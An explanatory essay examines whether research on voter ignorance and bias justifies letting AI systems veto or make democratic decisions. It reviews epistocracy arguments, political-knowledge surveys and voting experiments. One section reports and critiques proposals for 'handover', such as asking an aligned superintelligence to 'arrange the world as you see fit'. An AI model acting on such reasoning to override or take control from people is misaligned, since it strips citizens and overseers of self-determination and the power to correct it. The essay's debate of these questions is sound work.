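# Does evidence of voter ignorance and bias support letting AI override democratic decisions?

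## The argument from voter incompetence to machine override

Epistocracy gives more political power to those who know more or judge better. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word from the Greek for knowledge and rule, but the idea is far older. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and in 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated. The modern debate draws on decades of surveys in which political scientists have found that many ordinary citizens know little about parties, policies and office-holders. Some economists and philosophers conclude that people with better judgment should be able to overrule these citizens.

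Those better judges used to be people, such as economists or university graduates, but may now be AI systems. Machine override means that an AI system's judgment replaces or cancels a democratic decision instead of informing it.

### Four roles for an AI system

Suppose a legislature is considering a tariff on imported steel. An AI system could be involved in four ways. It could inform voters, who would ask it what the tariff would do to prices and jobs and then vote as they please. It could advise officials, who would receive a forecast and a recommendation and be free to ignore both. It could hold a veto and strike down the tariff after the legislature passes it. Or it could set tariffs itself, without a vote.

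An AI's role counts as machine override only if it can veto or make decisions, because in other roles voters and their representatives keep the final say. The boundary is less firm in practice. Officials who follow every recommendation because they can no longer check the reasoning have the final say only formally. And a veto that a legislature created and can repeal next year takes less power from voters than one that no election can remove.

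An AI system's mistakes can also do more harm when it overrides voters than when it informs them. A voter who gets a bad answer about tariffs can ask elsewhere, and other voters may have had better answers. If the system sets the tariff, its mistake binds everyone. Evidence that would justify using an AI system to inform voters may therefore be far too weak to justify giving it a veto.

### The argument in five premises

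Spelled out, the route from voters' failings to machine override looks like this:

1. Voters lack knowledge relevant to the choices they make.
2. Their errors do not cancel out.
3. Government decisions are worse as a result.
4. An available AI system would decide better.
5. Deciding better justifies overruling the voters.

Premise 1 does not lead to premise 3 on its own. If half the voters overrate the benefits of the tariff and half underrate them by the same amount, the average opinion is correct, and a politician who follows it will do the right thing. So the argument needs premise 2. Premise 3 also has to rule out the possibility that even errors that all point one way may do little harm, because voters mostly choose representatives, who may know better or have room to ignore voters' mistakes.

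Premises 1 to 4 are empirical and premise 5 is moral, although the division is not perfectly sharp because "worse" and "better" depend on the goal. A tariff may be a bad way to raise average incomes but a good way to sustain a steel town. Once people have settled on a goal, whether voters or an AI system would serve it better is a question of fact.

Research on voters bears directly only on premises 1 to 3. A survey can show that most people misjudge what the government spends its money on, but showing that a particular AI system would write a better budget requires testing that system on the same kind of decision and against the same standard. The word "available" also matters, because the comparison is with a system that somebody built and can alter, not with an imaginary perfect judge.

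Premise 5 can't be tested in either of these ways. Estlund put the objection to it this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment would work but still has no right to force it on the patient. Anyone who holds premise 5 has to explain why politics is different.

The five premises are a reconstruction. Versions of premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 appear in the work of the economist Bryan Caplan and the philosopher Jason Brennan, who both had human judges in mind. Recent advocates of handing control to AI rely on premises 4 and 5. None of them should be credited with the whole argument.

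### Human precedents

Caplan supplied the closest human model for a machine veto. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a 2006 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, he asked readers to imagine that the Council of Economic Advisers could invalidate legislation as "uneconomical". The Council is a small group of economists who advise the US president, and it has no power over Congress. Caplan based the imagined veto on the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution.

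Caplan reached that conclusion from the first three premises. He wrote that many economists accept that voters know little but think this is harmless because the errors cancel out. He compared the public's economic beliefs with those of professional economists and concluded that the errors compound. He also argued that voters mostly support what they think is best for society, and that this is part of the problem, because people with good intentions and false beliefs will sincerely back bad policies. Politicians who want to win then have to support those policies, though some need no pressure because they hold the same beliefs.

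Caplan's favourite remedy, ahead of the veto, was to take questions off the political agenda and leave them to markets and private choice, much as most democracies already do with religion. He also suggested giving college graduates an extra vote, as Britain did before 1949, and having officials use whatever leeway voters leave them. His one working example was monetary policy, which the American public has largely ceded to professional economists. That example is weaker support for override than it looks, because the Federal Reserve pursues goals that Congress wrote into law and can rewrite, which makes it a case of delegation.

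Caplan barely sketched how the Council's veto would work. He did not define "uneconomical" or say who could reverse a bad ruling. The missing definition is the more serious gap. Economists can estimate what a steel tariff costs consumers for each job it saves, but whether the jobs are worth that price is partly a question of values, on which economists have no special authority. An AI system with the same veto would face the same difficulty.

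Caplan anticipated the reply that people have a right to choose, whether or not they know what they are doing. He accepted it for choices that affect only the chooser, but argued that voting is different because everyone has to live with the consequences of an irrational majority's choice. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks majorities may do whatever they like, but a poor one to Estlund's question, since economists with a veto would also impose their mistakes on everyone else. Even if the majority has no unlimited right to rule, it does not follow that another group has any right to rule.

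He also noted that a majority is unlikely to vote to reduce its own power, which he called a catch-22. An AI veto faces the same problem. If voters must approve it, its supporters are relying on the judgment they have called unreliable. Imposing it without asking voters would mean it lacked their consent from the start, and the argument would then depend more on premise 5.

Brennan gave epistocracy its fullest recent defence in *Against Democracy* (2016), and his argument starts from rights. He argues that a defendant whose jury slept through the evidence, or convicted out of prejudice, has a complaint even if the verdict is correct, because nobody should lose liberty or property through a decision made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan holds that elections impose outcomes on people in much the same way, and that citizens are therefore entitled to a competent electorate. The arrangements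 he discusses include an exam for the right to vote, extra votes for the knowledgeable, and a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws but not write them.

This comes closer to meeting Estlund's challenge, because it gives the people on the losing end of a vote a grievance of their own. But it is conditional. Brennan claims that epistocracy would be preferable if it produced better results than democracy, even with the abuses to which real institutions are prone, and he treats whether it would as an empirical question. A right to competent decisions also doesn't establish who should make them, since an opaque AI system could violate that right just as a careless jury could.

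Replacing Brennan's council with a machine would change who loses power. A voting exam ranks citizens, and critics object that the most disadvantaged groups would do worst on it. An AI veto could leave citizens' votes equal but make them all count for less, so everyone would lose power except the people who train the system and can change it.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

People who build and write about AI use "handover" to mean ceding control over humanity's future to AI systems. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. As the technology writer Parekh recounts in *AI* (2026), Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer. Handoverists put human interests first and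 think that having aligned AIs (roughly, systems that reliably pursue the goals people want them to) in control may best serve those interests. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and Parekh lists his five versions of it as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

Critics have attacked the "God" version most. The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks Alexander favours it, though she is not certain of her reading. In the passage Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Another critic, Zhou (2026), also presents the proposal in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* as conditional on a superintelligence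 with godlike intelligence and benevolence.

That is an argument from the AI's expected merits. The quoted words contain no claim that voters are ignorant or biased, or that elections serve them badly. They do imply that humanity would steer itself less well than the AI would, but that could be true even of a perfectly informed electorate compared with a godlike judge. The argument therefore barely depends on premises 1 to 3, and new evidence about voters, good or bad, should hardly affect it. The passage also contains no evidence for premise 4. It is about what people should do if a superior and benevolent judge exists, and whether any actual system meets that condition is the point in dispute.

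Teslo first questions that condition, finding it unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean once an AI directed society, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement. Alexander's phrase "our own satisfaction" doesn't settle the question of consent, since a handful of engineers might be satisfied long before several billion other people were.

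Some of the support she describes has little to do with anyone's merits. A man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had been in San Francisco for about three weeks when she published, so the estimate is best treated as an impression from conversations.

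The dispute reached the general press on 25 November, when the news outlet Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that people should not trade away legitimacy or self-determination for safety or efficiency. Axios stood by its report.

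Amodei compared the case for rule by AI to the old case for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He is rejecting premise 5. His objection does not depend on voters being well informed or on AI systems being poor judges, so someone could accept every empirical premise and still agree with him.

He also complained that the report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A self-driving car does not override anyone's vote, so the distinction is sound, though limited. Castro presents this complaint alongside historian Yuval Noah Harari's worry that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics. If that happened, voters would have lost control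 without any formal override.

Other executives publicly took the same position. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta also warned against one. The article notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

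Some commentators doubted Amodei's denial that he supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that this support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points to an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely's larger complaint is that nobody voted for the attempt to replace human workers with machines, so it is odd for someone leading that attempt to appeal to democracy. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the denial is consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The nearest thing to a counterexample Mowshowitz could find was a 2023 slide that probably never had full company approval.

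Mowshowitz criticizes the position more harshly than the man who holds it. He writes that the leaders of most AI companies know handover is unpopular, and that they talk about democracy and human control without a worked-out plan for keeping either once superintelligent systems exist. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse than handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

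## What voters know and how it is measured

Researchers usually test political knowledge with a short quiz in an opinion survey. The political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter set the standard for these quizzes in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996). They defined political knowledge as factual information about politics that people keep in long-term memory. For surveys with little room, they recommended five questions: which party has more members in the House of Representatives, which party is more conservative, how large a majority Congress needs to override a president's veto, who decides whether a law is constitutional, and what office a named politician, such as the vice president, holds.

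Delli Carpini and Keeter also compared half a century of surveys and found that Americans knew about as much at the end as at the start, despite spending far longer in school. Around the average, many people knew a good deal and about as many knew almost nothing. Whites, men, older people and the better off scored well above Black Americans, women, the young and the poor, which is the basis of the objection to Brennan's voting exam.

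The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, runs a civics quiz every year. In its *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025), the centre begins by asking "Do you happen to know any of the three branches of government?" and then asks people to name them. It also asks them to name any rights that the First Amendment guarantees, without giving them a list. Rozansky (2026), in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*, reports the newest results, from 1,034 adults in August 2026. The table compares them with those of the two previous years.

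| Percent of US adults who named | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three branches | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Freedom of speech | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| Freedom of religion | 39 | 48 | 43 |
| Freedom of assembly | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Freedom of the press | 29 | 34 | 29 |
| Right to petition the government | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| All five First Amendment rights | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| None of the five | 21 | 18 | 24 |

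A quarter of the 2026 sample also listed the right to bear arms, which is protected by the Second Amendment. Other polls have found similar results. Shortly before the 250th anniversary of American independence, a Cato Institute poll found that almost half of respondents did not know what the celebrations were for (Veltman, 2026, *Nearly half of Americans surveyed don't know what America 250 commemorates*).

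The Annenberg figures also show why no single score should be taken literally. *Americans’ Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2022) reported that fewer than half of respondents could name all three branches of government. A year later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2023) put the figure at 66 percent. The rise reflected a change in how the centre interviewed people rather than a sudden gain in civics knowledge, and the centre published a separate paper on the effects of that change.

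### Opinions that come and go

Citizens who forget the right to petition could still govern themselves well if they had settled views about what the government should do. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, doubted that most Americans had such views. His evidence came from repeated interviews with the same national sample between 1956 and 1960.

Philip Converse first examined how people explained their opinions of the parties and candidates in 1956. Only 2.5 percent relied on a general outlook such as liberalism or conservatism, and another 9 percent came close. The largest group, 42 percent, judged politics by which social groups a party helped or hurt. Another 24 percent mostly credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, and 22.5 percent mentioned no policy at all. Democrats who talked about good times, or about no policy, were especially likely to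 switch to the Republican Dwight Eisenhower. Commentators who saw his victory as a turn to conservatism had therefore misread the voters who elected him.

Converse tested whether ordinary people have coherent politics and just lack the vocabulary to express them. He measured what he called constraint, meaning how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. A legislator who insists on tax cuts, for example, will probably oppose more welfare spending. Among the public, people who wanted more welfare services were, if anything, keener on cutting taxes. Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public, using a correlation that runs from 0 (no connection) to 1. Opinions on different domestic issues had an average correlation of 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. The correlation between opinions and party preference was 0.39 among the candidates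 and 0.11 among the public.

In Converse's best-known result, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side when interviewers asked them the same policy question again two years later. If they had answered at random, about 10 in 20 would have. He estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side again, but he inferred this from their votes, not from repeat interviews.

If people had gradually changed their minds, their answers four years apart should have matched less well than their answers two years apart, but on most questions they matched equally well. Converse therefore proposed what he called a "black and white" model, in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. If 6 people in 20 have fixed opinions and the other 14 toss a coin each time, about 7 of the 14 will give the same answer twice by chance, so about 13 of the 20 will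 give matching answers. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that under 20 percent of the electorate had real opinions on it. The model fitted less well on other questions, where some people had apparently changed their minds for good.

Vague questions could also produce unstable answers. Converse replied that wording could not be the only cause, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions. But the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and found that most of the instability came from imprecise questions, and that politically interested people were not much steadier than the rest. If Achen is right, the public has more real opinions than the figure of 13 in 20 implies. Either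 way, party loyalty was much more stable than opinions on policy, so unstable policy opinions do not mean that people vote at random.

### How the question changes the score

Factual quizzes have measurement problems, beginning with how answers are marked. The American National Election Studies (ANES), the main academic survey of US voters, used to ask people what job William Rehnquist, then chief justice, held. The marking rules gave no credit to someone who called him the main judge on the Supreme Court. Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Knowing the Supreme Court?*, argued that much of what scholars thought they knew about public ignorance of the Court rested on flawed procedures like this one.

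Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, re-examined the original answers to the 2000 survey and judged 8 percent fully correct and another 25 percent nearly correct. Counting the nearly correct answers as correct would have raised the score from 8 to 33 percent.

Gibson and Caldeira preferred multiple choice. In their experiment, 46 percent of respondents picked John Roberts, Rehnquist's successor as chief justice, from three names. That was 39 points higher than the share who correctly gave his job in answer to an open question. Bullock and Rader pointed out that the comparison was flawed because the two groups faced different tasks as well as different formats. One group saw the name and had to supply the job, while the other saw the job and had to pick the name.

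Multiple choice also has a weakness that open questions lack, because the score depends on which wrong answers are offered. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2012 who the chief justice was, it listed Roberts with two other justices, one of them Rehnquist, and the Senate leader Harry Reid. 34 percent chose correctly. The ANES asked the same question that year with two little-known lawyers among the four names, and 69 percent chose correctly.

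Bullock and Rader then ran an experiment in March 2017 to isolate this effect. They asked 1,961 adults questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate, keeping the wording the same and randomly varying the answer options. Offering five options instead of three lowered the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points, and offering plausible wrong answers instead of obscure ones lowered it by 24. Compared with an open question, three easy options raised scores by 35 points, but five hard ones raised them by only 6. Most of the apparent advantage of multiple choice therefore came from making the questions easy.

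Some of the extra correct answers are luck. If a share *k* of people know the answer and everyone else guesses blindly among *m* options, the share who get it right will be

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

If people who don't know the answer guess blindly, a score of 69 percent on a question with four options means that about 59 percent knew it, and a score of 60 percent on a question with two options means that only 20 percent did. Real guesses are often better than blind, since a person may rule out an odd name, so even these corrected figures can overstate what people know.

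### Money, time and party loyalty

People may also score badly on knowledge surveys because they have no reason to try. Prior and Lupia, in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, tested this with 1,220 Americans in the weeks before the 2004 presidential election. Everyone answered 14 questions, and a random half earned a dollar for each correct answer. Separately, half had one minute per question, while the others had 24 hours for the whole quiz and could look things up.

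People who had a minute to answer and were not paid averaged 4.5 correct answers out of 14. Payment raised the average to 5.0 (11 percent higher), which must have come from trying harder to remember. A full day without payment raised it to 5.4 (18 percent above the original 4.5), and a day with payment raised it to 5.6 (24 percent above). Prior and Lupia conclude that ordinary surveys underestimate people's capacity for informed decisions. These results support that conclusion, but the underestimate is about one question in 14. Even with a day to search and a dollar for each correct answer, respondents averaged only 40 percent correct.

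The gains were also uneven. Payment helped moderately interested people most, raising their score from 3.9 to 5.2, and it widened the gap between white and non-white respondents from 0.8 questions to 2.3. Standard quizzes may therefore understate how unequally people remember political facts. Time to look up answers, by contrast, brought people with little interest in politics much closer to the most interested, and it raised the score of respondents over 60 from 4.6 to 6.3 without any payment. Many people who don't remember political facts can find them when they have a reason to.

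A different problem arises when an answer makes one party look good. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about matters of fact, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may believe what they say, or they may be cheering for their side. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) used money to distinguish sincere belief from cheering in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. According to *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, one group in the first experiment just answered the questions, while another entered a draw for a gift card in which every correct answer improved the odds. The draw cut the average gap between the parties by more than half.

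When only correct answers earn money, people who don't know the answer have little reason to stop giving the one that favors their party. In a second experiment, Bullock and colleagues therefore also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", and the partisan gap shrank by about 80 percent. They concluded that Americans know little about politics but are often aware of how little they know.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reached a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015). In two nationally representative surveys about economic conditions, some people could earn money for correct answers and others saw an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Either approach substantially reduced the partisan differences. The appeal's effect suggests that many people had treated the factual questions as requests for their opinion.

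These experiments weaken the claim that supporters of the two parties hold very different factual beliefs. They are less reassuring about elections, because nobody pays voters for accuracy either. Someone who knows that unemployment fell but says it rose when nothing is at stake might also ignore that knowledge when voting.

### Not knowing, guessing and believing something false

A person may answer a quiz question wrongly because they don't know the answer, because they are guessing, or because they are sure of something untrue. Most scoring systems treat all three alike, although blind guesses may cancel out across many voters and a widely shared false belief will not.

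Surveys that let people say they don't know help separate ignorance from false belief. In the Pew Research Center's *Chief Justice Thurgood Marshall?* (2010), 28 percent correctly picked Roberts as chief justice from four names, 53 percent said they did not know, and 18 percent chose a wrong name, including the 8 percent of respondents who chose Marshall, who had died in 1993. Although 72 percent failed to identify the chief justice, at most 18 percent believed that someone else held the post, and some of them were surely guessing.

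The political scientist Matthew Graham found that asking people how certain they are separates guesses from beliefs less well than researchers had assumed. In *Measuring Misperceptions?* (2023), he asked people about subjects such as climate change, vaccine side effects and the Covid death toll, and later asked them again. Even people who had claimed to be 100 percent certain of a falsehood often gave a different answer the second time. Their answers were about as unstable as those of people who were completely certain that electrons are larger than atoms, a mistake unrelated to politics.

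Graham argues that most of these people never held a firm false belief. They worked out an answer on the spot from things they half knew, and were then too confident in it. He calls such answers "miseducated" guesses. People who reported low or middling certainty were close to guessing blindly. Surveys that count every wrong answer as a misperception therefore exaggerate how many people firmly believe falsehoods. But miseducated guesses are not random, and if many people reason from the same mistaken assumption, they will err in the same direction, even if each would drop the answer fairly easily.

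The economists Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat tested knowledge of current affairs in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (2024). A panel of journalists identified each month's major political stories, and the researchers mixed these with invented ones to test 15,000 Americans in 11 monthly surveys. Using a statistical model, they estimated that if people were shown one true story and one fake, 47 percent would confidently choose the true story, 3 percent would confidently choose the fake, and the rest would be unsure.

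In Angelucci and Prat's test, people were often unsure about the main news but rarely confident in a wrong answer. The test was fairly easy, since it used the biggest stories and people only had to recognize them. People were somewhat better at spotting true stories that suited their own party, but differences linked to social and economic position were up to ten times as large. That fits the unequal spread of political knowledge that Delli Carpini and Keeter had found three decades earlier.

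### Which facts a voter needs

Arthur Lupia, who ran the payment experiment with Prior, raises a deeper objection that better measurement does not answer. He has argued for years that a low quiz score shows incompetence only if people need the quizzed facts to make the choice in front of them, meaning that they would choose differently after learning those facts. His best-known example of voters managing without detailed knowledge is his study of ballot measures on car insurance. His position is a minority one in his field, and Caplan, in Bet On It's *How Egalitarianism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, called it a "contrarian defense of the competence of the average voter".

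Lupia's argument applies easily to the chief justice's name, because voters do not elect the chief justice and cannot remove him. Outside the Beltway's *72% of Americans Can't Pick Chief Justice Out of Lineup* argues that keeping track of who sits on the Court is of little use because justices serve for life, and that the Court's rulings on controversial policies matter far more. Someone who cares about abortion law needs to know that presidents nominate justices and which kind of justice each candidate would choose, but learning the name "John Roberts" would not change that person's vote.

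By contrast, knowing the facts about the estate tax, one of the subjects in the 2004 quiz, could change some people's votes. Suppose a woman that year wants to leave her $400,000 house to her children. One candidate promises to repeal the federal estate tax, and the other would keep it and spend the money on schools. She cares about schools but thinks the tax would take part of the house, so she votes for repeal. The tax applied only to estates above $1.5 million. Had she known that, she would have voted the other way without any change in her values. Her neighbour, who thinks it wrong to tax inheritance at all, would vote for repeal even if he knew the threshold.

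Ilya Somin, a law professor who wrote *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), replies that voters do need many of the quizzed facts. A voter who does not know which party controls Congress will have trouble deciding whom to blame for what Congress did. Somin also argues that people who lack basic facts are unlikely to know more obscure ones. Delli Carpini and Keeter's data support him here, since people who knew about one area of national politics generally knew about others. On this view, the chief justice question works like an item in a vocabulary test, where people who know a word tend to know many others, even if nobody needs that particular word.

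In *Against Democracy*, Brennan argues that political knowledge quizzes overstate what voters know, because they mostly test simple facts that anyone could look up. To judge a tariff, a voter would also need some grasp of economics, which is much rarer and harder to acquire.

Somin's argument is good evidence about which people know more than others. It is weaker evidence that the least informed know too little, because a test can rank people accurately without establishing how much knowledge is enough. Brennan's argument implies a standard, but a very high one. If voters need to know social science to choose well, most members of Congress might not know enough either.

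Prior and Lupia chose 12 of the 14 questions in their own quiz for their relevance to the 2004 election, including questions about the candidates' positions on tax cuts and education. People still got only about a third of the answers right, which is hard to dismiss as a failure at trivia. But voters may not need to know the answer to every question that is relevant to a campaign. One item asked what percentage of Americans had no health insurance, and the official answer was 15.6. A voter who knew that tens of millions were uninsured, and which candidate would do more to cover them, could vote on the issue without knowing the exact percentage.

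## Why one vote gives little reason to learn or to think carefully

Prior and Lupia's respondents answered more questions correctly when they had a day to look things up, but few people do that kind of research before an election. The usual explanation is that it would not be worth their time. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance in a 1957 journal article, *Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, and developed the idea in a book the same year.

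Downs assumed that people should gather more information only if they expect it to be worth more than what they give up to get it, mostly time. He excluded political news that takes no extra effort to get, such as what people hear on the car radio or in conversation. Any further information is worth gathering only if it helps the voter support the party that would serve them better. But a voter gains nothing by supporting the better party unless that one vote decides the election. Downs described the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes" (quoted in DBx 2017), and concluded that even a trivial effort to learn more outweighs the return.

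Everyone might be better off if everyone learned more about politics. A well-informed electorate would force governments to serve the majority, and people would benefit whether or not they had learned anything themselves. Each person therefore does best by leaving the learning to others, and then nobody does it. Governments solve the same problem in national defence by making everyone pay taxes. Downs thought they could not similarly require political knowledge, because it is hard to measure and people disagree about how much each citizen should have.

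He allowed exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. The political scientist John Marshall adds reputation as a motive in *Signaling Sophistication*. In his model, people learn about politics partly to look sophisticated to their friends, and those who already know a lot learn more to stay ahead. Of all these motives, only the expectation of a close election depends on the chance of casting the deciding vote.

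### What a better vote is worth

On Downs's account, learning is worth the trouble only if

*p* × *d* × *B* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is what the voter gains if the better candidate wins, *c* is what the voter gives up to learn, and *d* is how much learning raises the voter's chance of picking the better candidate. If a voter would otherwise toss a coin but could learn enough to be right 70 percent of the time, *d* is 0.2.

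Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated *p* a week before the 2008 US presidential election. A candidate wins by carrying enough states, so they multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed to win by the chance that its vote would be tied if it were needed. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote mattered most, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

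Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off under one candidate. If learning turned a certain mistake into a certain right choice (a *d* of 1), it would be worth $10,000 divided by 60 million, or about 0.017 cents. In New Mexico it would have been worth a tenth of a cent. When pakremp applied the same method state by state, the highest estimate was New Hampshire's, at about 1 in 1 million, which would make the information worth only one cent.

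These figures assume that voters care only about themselves. If electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the total benefit would be $30 billion. For a voter who values other people's gains as much as her own, a 1 in 60 million chance of securing that benefit is worth $500.

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this reasoning to explain why people vote at all. *Voting is Rational After All* (Naked Capitalism, 2008), a column by one of them, explains why the result does not depend on the size of the country. In an electorate ten times as large, each vote is about a tenth as likely to be decisive, but ten times as many people benefit if the better candidate wins.

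Concern for others therefore weakens Downs's argument considerably, though $500 is a generous estimate. If the voter values a stranger's dollar at ten cents, and an evening's reading would raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 50 to 70 percent, the reading is worth $10 to her. That might justify the evening, but it would hardly justify a course in trade economics.

The column also points out that the benefit to society need not be real to affect how people vote. A man who wrongly believes that a steel tariff would enrich the whole country has as much reason to turn out as someone who is right. He has reason to check his belief only if he suspects it might be wrong.

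### Comforting beliefs at a low price

Caplan accepts that people mostly vote for what they think is best for society, but doubts that they think carefully about what that is. In his Cato Unbound essay, he argues that economists have overemphasized rational ignorance. If people had simply never studied immigration, they should say that they don't know how it affects the economy. Instead, Caplan sees people who are sure that it is a disaster and get angry when someone disagrees.

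His alternative, rational irrationality, starts from the observation that some beliefs feel better than others. Blaming foreigners for economic trouble, for example, is more pleasant than blaming oneself. Giving up such a belief is uncomfortable, so people do it more readily when keeping it would leave them worse off.

False beliefs vary enormously in how much they harm the person who holds them. Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking can ruin his life, but someone who underestimates the benefits of immigration will probably live just as he would have if he had known the truth. His mistaken vote costs him personally the same fraction of a cent that Downs's voter saves by not learning. If the belief gives him any comfort, he is better off keeping it. Caplan compares the result to air pollution, where one person's contribution is barely noticeable but millions together can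 do serious harm.

For the argument about overruling voters, the most important difference between the two theories is whether they predict that voters will make the same mistakes. Ignorant people may guess in all directions, so their mistakes may cancel out, but if millions of people find the same false belief comforting, their mistakes will point the same way. Rational irrationality is also testable, because it predicts that people will think more carefully when a mistake would do them more harm.

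Some of the survey evidence supports this prediction. Partisan differences over facts shrank when Bullock and colleagues paid people for correct answers. But payment may have changed what people said without changing what they believed. The confidence Caplan describes is also less common than he suggests, at least about facts. Angelucci and Prat found that people were rarely confident in a false news story, and Graham found that people who claimed complete certainty often gave a different answer later.

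### Elections in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the price of information and the value of a correct decision, then see what people buy. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, ran laboratory elections with 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of 3, 7 or 13 decided by majority vote whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Everyone in the group earned 100 points (one dollar) if the majority was right.

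Before voting, each student could pay to draw a ball from the jar. In some sessions the ball always matched the jar's color, and in others it matched 70 percent of the time. Nobody could abstain. Each session had 25 rounds, with new groups every round.

Suppose a student in a group of seven can pay 8 points for a draw that is right 70 percent of the time. Her vote matters only if the other six split three to three, which has a probability of about 0.31 if they all guess. The draw raises her chance of being right by 0.2, so with 100 points at stake it is worth 0.31 × 0.2 × 100, or about 6 points. A student who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore not buy it. In a group of three, everyone should buy the draw because each vote is more likely to decide the outcome.

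| Group size | Accuracy of a draw (%) | Cost in points | Predicted to buy (%) | Bought (%) | Groups that chose correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 5 | 100 | 70 | 69 |
| 7 | 70 | 5 | 67 | 77 | 82 |
| 3 | 70 | 8 | 100 | 58 | 65 |
| 7 | 70 | 8 | 0 | 51 | 71 |
| 13 | 70 | 8 | 0 | 46 | 76 |
| 3 | 70 | 25 | 0 | 27 | 56 |
| 3 | 100 | 8 | 83 | 82 | 99 |
| 7 | 100 | 8 | 45 | 56 | 95 |

When a draw revealed the right answer for certain, students behaved much as the theory predicted and bought less information in larger groups. When draws were unreliable, about half bought information that was not worth the price, and group size had no statistically significant effect on how many did. The theory predicted that groups of 13 would do no better than a coin toss, but they were right 76 percent of the time. Price had a clearer effect than group size. In groups of three, 58 percent bought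 an unreliable draw when it cost 8 points, and 27 percent did when it cost 25.

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the extra buying to a mixture of mistakes and a dislike of risk. Civic duty is an unlikely cause, because the instructions never mentioned voting or elections. Some of the extra buying may be a general habit. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues found that both individuals and groups gathered too much costly information before a decision when they had to fix the amount in advance.

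Voters do not always buy too much information, however. Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2014), in *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, ran a similar experiment with students in Mexico City. A draw pointed to the correct decision two times in three and cost each student a random amount, from 1 to 100 points, while a correct decision was worth 1,000. Under majority rule, 56 percent of students should have bought information in groups of three and 39 percent in groups of seven, but 33 percent did so in both.

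Students in this experiment could abstain, and those who had bought no information should have, leaving the choice to people who knew something. More than 60 percent of the students without information voted anyway. Elbittar and colleagues suggest that these students trusted their hunches about the jar, and they classify about 40 percent of all participants as voters of this kind.

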